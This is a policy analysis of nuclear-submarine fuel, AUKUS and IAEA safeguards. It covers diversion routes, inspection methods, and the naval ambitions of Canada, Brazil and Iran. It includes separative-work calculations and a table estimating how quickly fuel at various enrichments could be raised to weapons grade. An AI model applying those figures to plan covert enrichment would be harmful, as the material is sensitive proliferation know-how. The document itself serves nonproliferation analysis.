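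Submarine fuel becomes less suitable for weapons as the reactor runs. Grape, Branger and colleagues (2023), in *Simulating submarine reactor fuel in light of the AUKUS deal*, modelled a Virginia-class core that started at 93 to 97.3 per cent enrichment and ran for about 33 years. The uranium left at the end was still HEU, but of a low grade, because the reactor had turned part of the uranium-235 into uranium-236. That isotope dilutes the fuel and is hard to remove, since it weighs almost the same as uranium-235. The core also contained several kilograms of plutonium, but much of it was plutonium-238, which emits a lot of heat. Grape and colleagues conclude that neither the uranium nor the plutonium would be well suited to weapons.

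This result applies to a core that has served its full term. If a submarine were retired early, after an accident or because Australia abandoned the programme, its fuel would contain more uranium-235 and less uranium-236.

To make a weapon from a stored core, Australia would have to remove it from a site under full safeguards and build a secret reprocessing plant. That is unlikely, but the fuel will need guarding for a very long time. The fuel will also become easier to handle, because caesium-137, a major source of its penetrating radiation, loses half its radioactivity every 30 years.

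A country that makes its own low-enriched naval fuel would seek the plutonium in its used cores. Because it has to refuel, it would collect those cores faster than a country that doesn't, but it would need a reprocessing plant to extract the plutonium. If it also had an enrichment plant, it would have little reason to get weapon material this way.

### Overstating what the navy needs

A government could also build up a reserve by asking for more fuel than its submarines use. Outsiders would struggle to prove the exaggeration, because a reactor's fuel consumption is secret. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Nonproliferation and Disarmament Challenges of Naval Nuclear Propulsion* warns that nuclear-armed states could similarly use their naval reactors to justify large stocks of HEU that they could quickly turn into weapons.

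The exaggeration need not be large. If a country exaggerated the uranium needed for 500 kg cores by 10 per cent, it would gain about 47 kg of uranium-235 from each core, nearly two significant quantities. The same exaggeration with Philippe's 7 per cent core would yield about 8 kg, or a tenth of a significant quantity.

The government could keep the stockpile openly and would have to hide only that the navy did not need it. It could do this for years, then take the material when it decided to build a bomb. Hoppenbrouwers warns that a reserve of HEU not yet made into fuel could disappear before other countries had time to respond.

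Philippe suggests limiting the naval stockpile to two cores per reactor, one in the submarine and one in reserve. Three cores for one submarine would then be a warning sign. The limit would work well for low-enriched fuel, but a single spare core of highly enriched uranium could hold up to 19 significant quantities.

Australia has little scope to exaggerate how much fuel its submarines need. Its suppliers design the cores, know what is in them and deliver each one sealed. Each core lasts the life of the boat, so Australia has no obvious reason to order a spare.

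### Using the navy to justify an enrichment plant

The most plausible route is for a government to claim, before it has a working submarine, that its future navy needs an enrichment plant and fuel more enriched than power stations require. *Submarine Nuclear Reactors* (Thielmann, 2012) raised this concern after Iran announced plans for a nuclear submarine. In *Reducing Risks from Naval Nuclear Fuel* (Lobner, Moore and colleagues, 2018), Squassoni, who introduced the essays, adds that a naval programme gives a credible reason for enriching uranium to any level.

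The enrichment plant would stay under safeguards, but Carlson describes two ways to misuse it. If the plant were large and its operators had prepared in advance, they could reconfigure it and remove significant quantities of HEU within days. They would have to hide only the preparations, because they would aim to finish before other countries could intervene. Or a factory that made centrifuges for the declared plant could make extra ones for a secret plant. The state might have to hide the secret plant for months or years, but that plant could be quite small if it started with low-enriched uranium from the naval programme.

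Carlson thinks a would-be proliferator would probably prefer this to taking fuel out of a submarine. That seems right, since the state would keep any submarines it built and could spend decades acquiring enrichment skills for an apparently lawful purpose.

A navy that imports its fuel sealed and ready-made needs no enrichment plant, so its government can't use the submarines to justify building one. Australia could still build a plant for another purpose. The Arms Control Association's *AUKUS as a Nonproliferation Standard?* notes that Australia has extensive experience of developing enrichment technology and once had a strong interest in nuclear weapons, though its government has shown no sign of wanting to enrich uranium now.

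### How much does low enrichment help?

Engineers measure the effort of enrichment in separative work units. The amount of work depends on the masses of uranium going in (F, the feed), coming out enriched (P, the product) and left over (W, the waste), and on their enrichments f, p and w:

work = P × V(p) + W × V(w) − F × V(f)

where V(x) = (2x − 1) × ln[x / (1 − x)].

Suppose a plant turns natural uranium into 1 kg of uranium enriched to 93 per cent and leaves waste at 0.3 per cent. It needs about 225.5 kg of feed and produces 224.5 kg of waste. The values of V are 2.22 for the product, 5.77 for the waste and 4.87 for the feed, so the formula gives about 200 units of work.

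If the plant starts with uranium at 19.75 per cent, it needs only 4.77 kg of feed for the same product, and the work falls to about 20 units. The other 180 units, or nine-tenths of the total, went into enriching the uranium to 19.75 per cent.

The table applies the formula to one significant quantity, about 27 kg of uranium enriched to 93 per cent. The last column assumes a hidden enrichment plant that can do 5,000 units of work a year, and leaves out the time needed to build the plant and convert the fuel.

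| Starting enrichment | Share of work already done | Uranium needed | Work remaining | Time in the plant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.71 per cent (natural) | None | 6,060 kg | 5,380 units | 13 months |
| 6 per cent | 75 per cent | 440 kg | 1,370 units | 100 days |
| 7 per cent | 77 per cent | 370 kg | 1,220 units | 89 days |
| 19.75 per cent | 90 per cent | 130 kg | 540 units | 39 days |
| 93 per cent | All | 27 kg | None | None |

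A state could go faster by wasting more uranium. With 160 kg of feed enriched to 19.75 per cent and waste at 5 per cent, the plant would finish in about 20 days.

The IAEA's scale for low-enriched uranium can also make a core look less dangerous than it is. A core holding 465 kg of uranium-235 in fuel enriched to 19.75 per cent would count as about six significant quantities, but would yield about eighteen after further enrichment.

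Low enrichment still slows a proliferator, because nobody can make a practical bomb from the fuel as it is. The state has to remove the cladding, purify the uranium, turn it into a gas, enrich it and turn it back into metal. With HEU it can skip the conversion to gas and the enrichment. Princeton physicist von Hippel (2021) argues that the IAEA would have a good chance of detecting the extra enrichment, especially in a country with an Additional Protocol. Low-enriched fuel would also be of little use to terrorists, who could make a simple bomb from stolen HEU but are very unlikely to have an enrichment plant.

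This protection is strongest in a country that cannot enrich uranium. A country that makes its own naval fuel already has an enrichment plant and the experts to run it, so the delay there may be weeks. Much depends on how closely inspectors watch the plant. Fuel enriched to 6 or 7 per cent gives inspectors noticeably more time than fuel at just under 20 per cent.

### What would low-enriched fuel cost a navy?

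A low-enriched core has to be larger than a highly enriched one or be refuelled more often. In 1995 the US Office of Naval Reactors estimated that a low-enriched core lasting as long as a Virginia-class submarine would need three times the volume. This would make the hull about a metre wider and the boat 1,000 tons heavier. If the core stayed the same size, the navy would have to refuel it up to three times.

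By 2016 the office thought a denser fuel might reduce this to one refuelling. It estimated that the research would take 15 years and cost about $1 billion, and that building a prototype and a production line would then take at least another ten years and several billion dollars. It expected each low-enriched core to cost 25 to 35 per cent more than an HEU one.

Philippe and von Hippel doubt that the hull would have to grow. They infer from the size of the navy's shipping casks that the existing core is no more than 1.2 metres high. Doubling its volume would add about 30 cm to its height, in a submarine 10 metres across. Their argument is reasonable, but they didn't have access to the secret design. The shielding and machinery around a larger core might also have to change.

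France avoids the problem by refuelling every seven to ten years, during overhauls that its submarines need anyway. Hatches keep the extra work to a few weeks at most, and the average enrichment in its new *Suffren* class is below 6 per cent. Philippe and von Hippel add that hatches make a faulty reactor easier to repair. The US Navy nevertheless prefers cores that never need refuelling, and in 2018 the first Trump administration told Congress that switching to low-enriched fuel would bring the navy no benefit.

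Enrichment is not the only thing that matters for safeguards. France's fuel would be harder to turn into a bomb than Australia's, which will already be weapons grade, but it would also be easier to remove. Carlson considers the HEU a positive feature of AUKUS because it allows a reactor that Australia never has to open. Carlson would still bar non-nuclear-weapon states from producing HEU, and from receiving it if they could get at the fuel.

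### Is Australia the danger, or the countries that follow?

Acton (2021), in *Why the AUKUS Submarine Deal Is Bad for Nonproliferation*, partly accepts Carlson's point about sealed cores and says it would probably be persuasive if Australia were the worry. But Acton has "no real concerns" that Australia will misuse its fuel. Acton fears that another country's government will later use a naval programme as cover for a bomb and cite Australia in its defence.

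Acton starts from the idea that safeguards deter cheating only if a government expects to be punished as well as caught. Punishment depends on other governments, and they are less willing to act when a rule seems to apply only to some countries. After Iran's secret nuclear programme was discovered in 2002, the United States wanted Iran to give up enrichment entirely. Iran compared itself to Japan, which also enriched uranium. Germany, which had its own enrichment industry, resisted the American demand. In 2006 the Security Council told Iran only to suspend enrichment.

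Acton expects the same to happen with naval fuel. Before AUKUS, a country that removed uranium from safeguards for a submarine could expect a strong reaction, perhaps including sanctions or military action. Once Australia has done so with American and British help, the next country can ask why it should be treated differently. Acton grants that "Australia is not Iran" is a fair answer, but thinks it will have little influence in diplomacy.

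Acton proposed limiting the damage by giving Australia low-enriched fuel, with French help, and publishing conditions that any later country would also have to meet. These included an Additional Protocol, a long clean record with the IAEA, fuel made by a nuclear-weapon state, and no enrichment or reprocessing at home while the submarines were in service. Australia now meets several of these conditions, but its fuel will almost certainly be highly enriched uranium. It has also ruled out enrichment only for naval propulsion, not for other purposes.

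No state has yet used paragraph 14, so the fact that none has used it to get a bomb proves little. A better reason to doubt that states would use it this way is that there are easier ways to get a bomb. Iraq hid its nuclear work at undeclared sites, and North Korea announced that it was leaving the treaty. Neither needed a submarine, which is slow to develop and expensive. A Virginia-class boat cost about $2.7 billion in 2016. A state that invokes paragraph 14 must also tell the IAEA what it is doing, which makes it a poor route to a secret weapons programme. Carlson expects very few countries to try, and calls warnings of a "Pandora's box" overstated.

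These replies are strong against the argument that countries will buy submarines to steal the fuel. They are weaker against Acton's concern that a naval programme makes it politically easier for a country to enrich uranium, which Carlson also regards as the more serious risk. Carlson answers that AUKUS sets a good example by showing that a country can have nuclear submarines without enriching uranium. But paragraph 14 does not oblige the next country to follow that example, and few countries could find a supplier willing to sell them sealed reactors.

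The evidence since 2021 is limited. Brazil's programme is decades older than AUKUS, so it is not evidence of the precedent's effect. The United States reportedly refused to supply South Korea with naval fuel in 2020, then approved its plan for nuclear submarines in 2025. That is the sort of change Acton feared, although the threat from North Korea may explain it just as well as AUKUS does.

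## What can inspectors verify without seeing the reactor?

Inspectors could probably confirm that nobody had removed fuel from a sealed submarine reactor. They could not confirm how much uranium it contained unless they had measured the fuel before the supplier welded the unit shut, and neither Britain nor the United States has to allow that. Once the submarine is in service, paragraph 14 gives the IAEA a right only to reports, so physical checks on the boat would depend on the consent of Australia and its suppliers.

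In 2014, Philippe designed an inspection system for a country that, like Brazil, makes its own naval fuel and refuels its submarines. In October 2021, three weeks after the AUKUS announcement, Carlson outlined checks for several kinds of programme and thought Australia's sealed reactors would be relatively easy to verify. *Addressing the Challenges of Nuclear Submarine Proliferation* (Rauf, 2026) lists separate measures for Australia, Brazil and South Korea, with question marks after many of the Australian ones, including the seals on the reactor compartment.

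### What does a navy need to hide?

Philippe argues that a navy can safely disclose more than it might like to. The total uranium-235 in a fresh core sets an upper limit on how long the reactor can run before refuelling, but reveals little about the submarine's performance in combat. The outer dimensions of a fuel element are also safe to disclose, because they don't show how coolant flows through it. The sensitive details are the element's internal shape and exact materials, which could give clues about how fast the reactor can change power or how well it withstands a nearby explosion.

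The argument is more convincing for Brazil than for Australia. If a core has to last 33 years, the amount of uranium in it indicates how much the submarine can run at high power over its life, and the US Navy may well want to hide that.

Reddie and Goldblum rank the stages of the naval fuel cycle by how much inspectors could learn from them. They rate uranium mining and enrichment low in sensitivity, fuel fabrication and spent fuel moderate, and the naval base high. They also think earlier work underestimated how hard it would be to get inspectors onto naval bases, which both Philippe's and Carlson's schemes require.

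### The inspectors' tools

A tamper-indicating seal leaves evidence if someone opens a reactor compartment, but it does not stop them. One type has a loop of optical fibre running through the parts that must be moved to open the compartment. Cutting the loop interrupts the light passing through it, and an electronic version records when this happens. On a submarine, the seal would have to store its data until the boat was in port, because a radio signal would reveal the boat's position. Even a stored log of temperature or vibration could reveal something about a voyage.

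The navy would also want to examine any electronic seal for hidden microphones, and the inspectors would then worry that the navy had altered it. One solution is for the inspectors to bring several identical seals, let the navy take one apart, and install another chosen at random.

Inspectors also need to know that they are looking at the same object as before. Close-up photographs of a weld can serve as a fingerprint, because its small irregularities are harder to copy than a serial number. The submarine needs an identifier too. Carlson warns that painted marks are not enough, since a navy could repaint one boat to pass it off as another.

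Measuring the fuel is more intrusive. Inspectors can estimate enrichment from the gamma rays that uranium-235 emits at a known energy. To estimate the quantity, they can fire neutrons into the fuel and count the extra neutrons released when uranium-235 atoms split. The full results could reveal how the fuel is built, so engineers have designed electronics called information barriers. These hide the raw data and display only the answer to an agreed question, perhaps as a green or red light. Carlson points to the Trilateral Initiative, in which the United States, Russia and the IAEA worked on ways to verify nuclear material whose shape and composition were secret. Reddie and Goldblum judged in 2018 that such systems were not yet ready for treaty use.

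The machine should compare the core with the declared amount of uranium-235, not with a low minimum. If a core should hold 465 kg and the machine tested only for at least 25 kg, someone could remove 17 significant quantities and the light would still be green. The comparison would need to be accurate to about 5 per cent, because 5 per cent of 465 kg is 23 kg. That may be difficult with naval fuel, which contains neutron-absorbing material that makes the uranium-235 count too low. The machine could correct for this if the navy supplied the amount of absorber, but the inspectors would then have to trust a secret number.

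Inspectors could also check whether the reactor has fuel and has been running. Carlson suggests neutron detectors outside the reactor and "flux tabs", small samples that record their total exposure to neutrons. Inspectors could also look for antineutrinos, particles that a running reactor emits and that no shielding can stop. All these methods could reveal how heavily the navy has used the submarine.

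| Tool | What it can establish | What it might reveal | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tamper-indicating seal | Nobody has opened the compartment | Details of voyages, if it records them | Accidental damage can look like tampering |
| Unique identifier | The unit or submarine is the original | Outer appearance and dimensions | Gives no information about the contents |
| Measurement behind an information barrier | The fuel matches the declaration | Fuel design, if the barrier fails | Very difficult once the fuel is inside a reactor |
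| Neutron or antineutrino detection | The reactor has fuel and has been running | Power output over time | Could miss the removal of a small part of the core |

### From the fuel factory to the shipyard

The power unit for the first SSN-AUKUS submarine will reach Australia with fresh fuel inside. Inspectors can best measure that fuel before the supplier welds the unit shut, because a reactor vessel's thick steel blocks nearly all the gamma rays from uranium-235. Rauf therefore wants inspectors to measure the fuel's quantity and enrichment at the British or American plant, photograph and mark the finished unit, and follow its paperwork to Australia.

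Australia cannot grant that access because its safeguards agreement gives inspectors rights only in Australia. The supplier countries have voluntary agreements, but these cover only the facilities those countries choose to offer. Australia's advance notice of the transfer will state the expected quantity of nuclear material, which the model agreement lets inspectors verify "if possible". Inspectors will probably not be able to do this for a welded unit, so the IAEA's accounts would begin with the supplier's figure.

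Independent estimates of the uranium in a reactor core cannot replace measurement. Rauf put the amount in one core at 200 to 250 kg in 2022 but at about 2,000 kg in 2026. The later figure may be a misprint, but outsiders have no measurement to check it against.

Carlson would accept a nominal figure, which is reasonable while the unit stays sealed. A nominal figure works less well if the seals fail or somebody has to open the unit, because inspectors would have no reliable figure to compare with what they found.

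For the journey, Rauf proposes that inspectors watch the loading and unloading and that the IAEA and the supplier both seal the transport container. The easiest stage to verify in Australia is the unit's time in the shipyard, when it should be under ordinary safeguards. Inspectors could visit every month, in line with the traditional goal for fresh HEU, and compare the weld with the photographs without learning anything about the fuel.

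Inspectors could check the unit's identity one last time as it goes into the hull, with covers hiding the surrounding machinery. Rauf also wants them to confirm that the submarine has no refuelling hatch and that the yard has no equipment for removing fuel. Inspectors could probably check much of this by eye before the shipyard joined the hull sections. After that, they would have to rely on evidence that nobody had cut the hull open.

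### Checks between patrols

The Article 14 arrangement will probably begin around this point, so any seals or port visits would have to be included in it or in a separate voluntary commitment.

Carlson suggests inspecting submarines in port, since their presence there is usually public knowledge. A typical patrol lasts 70 to 90 days, so inspecting each boat every three months, the traditional goal for irradiated HEU, would be possible, but the schedule would be tight. Rauf proposes inspecting the seals on Australia's submarines at least once a year. That is much less often, but a sealed reactor takes a long time to open, and Rauf would also require Australia to notify the IAEA of any maintenance period longer than 30 days.

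A government stealing fuel would not send that notice, so inspectors need another way to spot a submarine that stays in dock too long. They could use satellite images, cameras at the few docks where workers could cut open a hull, and the short-notice inspections that Rauf proposes. If these revealed a long stay, the navy would have to show that the reactor compartment was intact. The check would be much weaker if the navy could refuse because the repair was secret.

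A collision, a fire or years of changing pressure might also damage a seal without anyone tampering with it, and the inspectors would lose continuity of knowledge. In a civilian plant they would measure the fuel again. On the submarine they could use a neutron detector to check that the reactor still held a core, but they might not be able to rule out that someone had removed part of it. Rauf's proposal for several layers of seals would help, because the failure of one would not interrupt the record. The arrangement should also set out in advance what the navy must let inspectors do after a failure, since a government is unlikely to offer more access during a dispute.

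Submarines with refuelling hatches need more frequent checks. For Brazil, Rauf proposes inspecting the hatch seals at least every three months and during any port call longer than a week.

### Removing and storing the fuel

Philippe worked out how inspectors could monitor a refuelling without looking into the reactor. The navy places a covered workshop over the submarine in dry dock. Inspectors check the seals on the hatch and leave while the crew opens the reactor vessel, then return when the crew is ready to lift out the fuel. The crew moves each fuel element under water into a cask that hides its design, and the inspectors seal the cask. They also record the radiation from a random sample of casks so they can check later whether the contents have changed.

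At the end, the inspectors use a gamma-ray detector on a pole to confirm that no irradiated fuel remains in the vessel. They look for zirconium-95 and niobium-95, which have half-lives of about 64 and 35 days, so the test suits a reactor that ran recently. If a submarine were dismantled years after its reactor shut down, they would have to look for a longer-lived isotope, such as caesium-137.

This procedure would not suit Australia's sealed units, which have no hatch and whose fuel may never come out separately. Rauf wants Australia to promise never to open a core on its territory. Inspectors could then compare the retired unit's weld with the original photographs and seal the unit in a storage building. But they could not measure the contents of an unopened unit, so the IAEA would still rely on the supplier's original figure and a calculation of how much fuel the reactor had used.

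Australia must keep its used cores, so the seals have to last, or inspectors have to keep replacing them, for as long as the uranium remains usable. Philippe suggests measuring the heat of storage casks, which could help because spent fuel stays warm for decades and an infrared camera does not reveal the fuel's design. He also suggests moving all the spent fuel from a class of submarines straight into civilian storage once the navy retires the last one, so that a government cannot keep it in the naval account indefinitely.

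### Brazil's fuel factory and the differences between the designs

A country that makes its own fuel presents a problem that Australia avoids, because inspectors have to account for uranium while workers give it a secret shape. Philippe would put the secret work in a closed area with a single entrance, which Philippe calls a "black box". Inspectors would measure the uranium going in, when it is still in an ordinary form. The finished fuel would come out in casks, and the inspectors would measure and seal each one. When production stopped and no fuel was exposed, they could enter the area and look for anything left behind. The sum is the same as in any other plant:

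uranium in = uranium out in casks + uranium left inside + waste.

Inspectors could use an adapted neutron collar, which fits around a fuel element and measures the uranium in each centimetre of its length. They would need the element's exact length to calculate the total, which is one reason Philippe wants navies to treat outer dimensions as unclassified. The fuel element that Brazil exhibited in 2013 was about the size of a civilian one, so standard instruments might work on it. However, Philippe warns that this element may have been too weak for use at sea and that Brazil was studying other kinds of fuel.

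Carlson would keep the whole factory under full safeguards and cover the fuel from view if its shape was secret. In practice this might look much like Philippe's scheme, but the two differ legally. Philippe would transfer uranium to a separate naval account with its own inspection rules when it enters the factory, while Carlson would keep it under the ordinary agreement until it is in use in the submarine. Carlson's version would make it harder for a government to argue that the factory itself is exempt.

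| | Philippe | Carlson | Rauf |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main case | Home-made fuel and refuelled submarines | Sealed imported reactors, compared with other types | Australia, Brazil and South Korea separately |
| Fuel factory | Closed area, with measurement of all uranium in and out | Full safeguards, with covers over secret parts | For Brazil, full accounting and a number on each fuel element |
| Quantity in the core | Declared and verified | Nominal figure if the core stays sealed | For Australia, measured before sealing |
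| Submarine in service | Seals on the hatch | Port checks, seals and neutron detectors | Seals, checked yearly in Australia and quarterly in Brazil |
| Additional Protocol | Not a condition | Essential | Recommended for Brazil, with a substitute if it refuses |

Rauf's substitute for the Additional Protocol would give inspectors access to any facility connected with the submarine programme and let them take environmental samples wherever nuclear work might happen. Brazil would still have to agree, and it might object that the substitute was the protocol under another name. Rauf would also have inspectors monitor enrichment continuously and check the enrichment plant's nuclear material accounts every month. These measures are probably more valuable than the seals on Brazil's submarine, because the enrichment plant is the easier place to make bomb material.

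Rauf's list for South Korea is much shorter. It includes an initial declaration, annual reports, environmental sampling and access to relevant facilities, but no seals on the submarines or regular checks in port. A draft declaration would put the quantity and enrichment of the fuel in a sealed annex, so other governments might never see them. If Australia accepted seals and South Korea did not, the IAEA would apply different standards to two American allies.

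All these designs are still proposals that no inspector has tried on a nuclear submarine, and Philippe calls the 2014 model "mostly hypothetical". Some parts, such as seals, cameras and neutron collars, are well tested in civilian plants. The evidence is weakest for information barriers and for the assumption that a navy would let inspectors near its boats.

### Could the IAEA still draw its usual conclusions about Australia?

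The AUKUS partners say inspectors could check for diversion, misuse of declared facilities and undeclared activities. The Australian Permanent Mission to the United Nations, Vienna, repeated that promise in June 2026.

The promise about facilities is the easiest to keep. Australia has to declare the shipyard, maintenance sites and storage buildings, and inspectors can compare them with the designs it submitted. Misusing one of them to extract fuel would require heavy shielding and remote-handling equipment, which would be hard to hide from an inspector walking through. The navy could keep some rooms closed, but inspectors could still take environmental samples nearby.

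The conclusion about undeclared activities depends mainly on the Additional Protocol, which Australia has accepted. A government that took fuel from a submarine would still need a secret plant to recover the uranium, and inspectors can search for one without boarding the submarine. They can never prove that no secret plant exists, but that is true of every country.

With unbroken seals, matching welds and regular access in port, the IAEA could fairly report that it had found no sign that anyone had removed fuel, but not that it had measured the fuel and found it all there. Whether it could confirm that no fuel had been diverted therefore depends on what "confirm" means. According to the Newcastle Herald's *AUKUS nations deny nuclear treaty breach*, the partners' working paper relies on the welded units, saying that removing the material would be "extremely difficult" and would put the submarine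 out of action.

The IAEA already relies on seals for some civilian spent fuel in storage casks that it cannot easily reopen, but inspectors normally check that fuel before it goes into the cask. An early measurement of Australia's fuel would make the naval case much more like the civilian one. Without it, the IAEA has to trust two governments that helped set up the programme. That trust matters little as long as the unit stays sealed, because an error in the declared quantity does not help anyone reach the fuel. Even so, governments such as China's are unlikely to accept relying on it.

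The partners' statement is therefore plausible for Australia, but only if the arrangement contains several measures that paragraph 14 does not require.

| Stage | What the safeguards agreement provides | What needs further consent |
|---|---|---|
| Before transfer | Advance notice of the expected quantity and composition | Measurement at the supplier's plant |
| Storage in the shipyard | Ordinary inspections, seals and cameras | Access to secret details of the unit |
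| In service | Reports on total quantity and composition | Seals on the submarine, checks in port and radiation measurements |
| Retirement | Ordinary safeguards once the fuel returns to peaceful use | Inspections before that point |
| Long-term storage | Ordinary inspections, seals and cameras | Any measurement that might reveal the design |

The IAEA's 2024 report called advance notice a requirement but described the measures that need further consent as "possible verification and monitoring activities" and "voluntary transparency measures". It added that Australia "understands the importance" of giving inspectors access to relevant locations while the arrangement applies, which is less than a commitment to do so. If a future Australian government could withdraw a voluntary measure at will, the IAEA's conclusion would become less reliable just when other countries had most reason to worry.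 Seals and port checks should therefore be binding terms of the arrangement.

The cost of extra inspections should not be an obstacle. Carlson suggests that the country with the submarines pay for them, since they would take a tiny fraction of its defence budget. The AUKUS partners say Grossi considers the IAEA technically capable of designing safeguards for naval programmes (Australian Permanent Mission to the United Nations, Vienna). In 2025 the Australian Embassy and Permanent Mission to the United Nations, Vienna, said his technical assessment of the arrangement would guide the Board. That assessment will be useful to other governments only if it explains which conclusions depend on measurement and which on seals or the suppliers' word.

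### Could governments change the rule?

A good arrangement with Australia would not oblige Brazil, South Korea or any other country to accept the same checks. Several proposals would therefore change the general rule or establish an agreed way to apply it.

Reddie and Goldblum favour a supplementary protocol that countries could add to their existing safeguards agreements. Nuclear-armed states, which hold nearly all naval fuel, could join too. Reddie and Goldblum cite an estimate of more than 150 tonnes of HEU set aside for navies, mostly in the United States and Russia. A committee at the IAEA would start with the least sensitive stages, such as enrichment, and work towards naval bases as technology and trust improved. Countries that export nuclear technology could make the protocol a condition of supply.

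This would make the system less discriminatory, but the order of the stages is a problem. The protocol's first stage would add little in Australia or Brazil, because enrichment in non-nuclear-weapon states is already under safeguards. The gap in those two countries is in the submarine and perhaps the fuel factory. Signing would also be voluntary, and Brazil has so far refused the existing Additional Protocol. The Additional Protocol took from 1993 to 1997 to write, even with strong support after the discovery of Iraq's secret programme.

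Rauf proposes a standard arrangement that the IAEA's members would agree in advance and the Board would authorise. Each country would then negotiate confidential details for its own facilities. The AUKUS partners, who oppose a single model, are right that a sealed reactor and a refuelled one need different checks. But a standard could specify the required results, such as verified identification of every core and access after a seal is broken, and let the methods vary by reactor. A more serious objection is that governments might agree only on weak terms, which every later applicant could claim were sufficient.

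The Board could instead adopt a policy that narrows the exemption, for example by stopping safeguards only when fuel is inside a working submarine and restarting them when the navy retires the boat. Enrichment, fuel fabrication and storage would then never be exempt. Philippe thinks the agreement covering Brazil already implies something close to this, because its special procedures apply only while the material "is used for nuclear propulsion" or in operating a vehicle. Reddie and Goldblum suggest that the Director General could set out an interpretation for the Board or circulate one to all members.

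Such a policy would have a good legal basis on timing, because paragraph 14 lets the IAEA negotiate when the exemption begins and ends. Carlson would go further and have the IAEA refuse an arrangement to any state that lacks an Additional Protocol or produces its own HEU. Both conditions would reduce the risk of diversion, but paragraph 14 contains neither, and the Board cannot on its own add duties to a country's safeguards agreement. A government that met the written conditions could take a refusal to arbitration.

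States could also pledge never to use the exemption. This would need no negotiation with the IAEA, and a large group of signatories might make a later submarine programme politically harder to defend. The United Arab Emirates made a comparable promise in 2009, when it gave up uranium enrichment in a nuclear cooperation agreement with the United States. But the governments most willing to sign would be those with no interest in nuclear submarines. Australia, Brazil and South Korea would not join, and any signatory could change its mind unless the pledge was part of a treaty.

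Reddie and Goldblum also consider a non-binding code of conduct and private diplomatic requests between governments, either of which would be quicker than a protocol. But they warn that a state could ignore a code with few consequences, and that a private request would set no standard for other states.

Deleting paragraph 14 altogether would require changing each country's own agreement, which can be slow. In 2005 the IAEA's Board tightened a standard text that reduced inspections in countries with very little nuclear material, and nearly twenty years later some of those countries still had the old version. Also, because the treaty requires safeguards only on peaceful activities, a government might argue that deletion had put its naval fuel entirely outside the system, without even a duty to report how much it had.

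## Who else has sought nuclear submarines, before and after AUKUS?

Canada, Brazil, Iran and South Korea all showed an interest in nuclear propulsion before AUKUS, so the deal did not create the demand. After AUKUS, Brazil and South Korea formally approached the IAEA about terms for their naval fuel, and the United States, which had earlier refused to help South Korea, approved its submarines. AUKUS probably made both steps easier, though both countries had wanted these submarines for many years.

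In October 2021, weeks after the AUKUS announcement, Grossi said he could not rule out that other countries would use AUKUS as a precedent for their own submarine plans. One way to test this is to compare what governments did before 2021 with what they have done since.

### Canada's plan of 1987

In June 1987 Brian Mulroney's Canadian government published a defence white paper that proposed buying 10 to 12 nuclear-powered attack submarines. Diesel engines need air, so Canada's existing submarines could not stay under the Arctic ice for long. American and Soviet submarines could, and Canada had little idea when they passed through its northern waters. In 1985 an American icebreaker had crossed the Northwest Passage without asking Canada's permission, which made Arctic sovereignty a popular cause.

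Britain and France competed for the order. Britain offered its Trafalgar class, which used highly enriched fuel, and France offered a smaller submarine that ran on LEU. The British reactor was based on American technology, so Britain needed American consent to sell it. The US Navy disliked the idea, but in 1988 President Reagan indicated that he would let the sale go ahead. So more than thirty years before AUKUS, the United States was prepared to let a trusted ally without nuclear weapons have a naval reactor.

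Mulroney's government cancelled the plan in its April 1989 budget. It had estimated the cost at about 8 billion Canadian dollars, and critics expected it to be much higher. The government was trying to reduce its deficit, and the easing of the Cold War made the submarines harder to justify.

Arms control critics made much the same argument against Canada's submarine plan as others later made against Australia's. *Opening Pandora's Box?*, a 1988 study by Rauf and Marie-France Desjardins, covered nuclear submarines and the spread of nuclear weapons. But cost and domestic politics did more than these warnings to end the Canadian project. No other country followed Canada in approaching the IAEA over the next thirty years. This is only weak evidence that countries don't imitate each other, because Canada never got its submarines.

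### Brazil's programme before AUKUS

Brazil's navy began its nuclear programme in 1979, when the country was under military rule. It worked on a submarine reactor and on centrifuges to enrich the fuel. It kept both secret and accepted no international inspection of them. In 1987 the government announced that Brazil had learned to enrich uranium. In 1990 President Fernando Collor publicly closed a deep shaft at an air force site in the Amazon, which the military had apparently dug for a nuclear test.

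Brazil's navy gave the country an enrichment industry while other parts of the armed forces were at least exploring a bomb. That was much closer to what critics of paragraph 14 fear than anything Australia has done. Brazil did not use paragraph 14 for this, since it had no comprehensive safeguards agreement at the time and did not join the Non-Proliferation Treaty until 1998.

Brazil's naval plants came under inspection through a December 1991 agreement between Brazil, Argentina, the IAEA and ABACC, the two countries' joint inspectorate. Article 13 preserved the submarine project. Brazil's 1988 constitution allows nuclear activity only for peaceful purposes, which helps explain why its governments insist on calling propulsion peaceful.

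The Brazilian navy's reasons for wanting a nuclear submarine have stayed fairly constant as governments have changed. In the Falklands War of 1982, a British nuclear submarine sank an Argentine cruiser, and Argentina's main warships then stayed close to the coast. This showed South American navies that nuclear submarines could confine a surface fleet. Brazil later added protecting its offshore oil fields as a reason, and it has always valued mastering the technology for its own sake. In 2008 it signed a submarine agreement with France, which helps with the hull and other non-nuclear parts.

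### What did Iran say about naval reactors?

In June 2012 an Iranian admiral announced that Iran had started early design work on a nuclear submarine. Members of parliament then proposed nuclear-powered merchant ships, with fuel enriched to more than 50 per cent. Iran had no realistic prospect of building such a submarine soon, and Western analysts suspected it wanted a reason to enrich uranium further.

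Iran returned to the subject of naval nuclear propulsion in December 2016, after the US Congress extended a law on sanctions against the country. President Hassan Rouhani called this a breach of the 2015 nuclear deal and ordered Iran's atomic energy organisation to plan nuclear propulsion for ships. In early 2018 Iran told the IAEA that it had decided to develop the technology. The agency asked for details, since states must give it early design information on new facilities. Iran replied that the project would involve no facility for the first five years.

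That answer let Iran keep the option open without giving inspectors anything to examine. Iran has never asked for an Article 14 arrangement. When it began enriching uranium to 60 per cent in April 2021, five months before AUKUS, it mainly cited medical isotopes and the sabotage of its enrichment plant at Natanz. Iranian diplomats have since criticised AUKUS as a double standard, but Iran's main use of the naval argument came years before the pact.

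### Brazil's talks with the IAEA since 2021

Brazil formally asked to discuss special procedures in a letter dated 10 December 2021, less than three months after the AUKUS announcement. International Business Times reported that the request followed a similar move by the AUKUS countries. Brazil may well have thought it was a good time to ask, since the IAEA would now have to work out rules for naval fuel anyway.

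But the letter's date has another explanation. Duarte, a retired Brazilian ambassador, writes in *Brazilian Nuclear Submarine* that Brazil, ABACC and the IAEA Secretariat had already been in preliminary contact on the subject. Brazil also told the IAEA that its naval safety authority had issued a partial construction licence in line with the submarine's schedule. AUKUS could have affected when Brazil sent the letter, but Brazil would have had to send one eventually.

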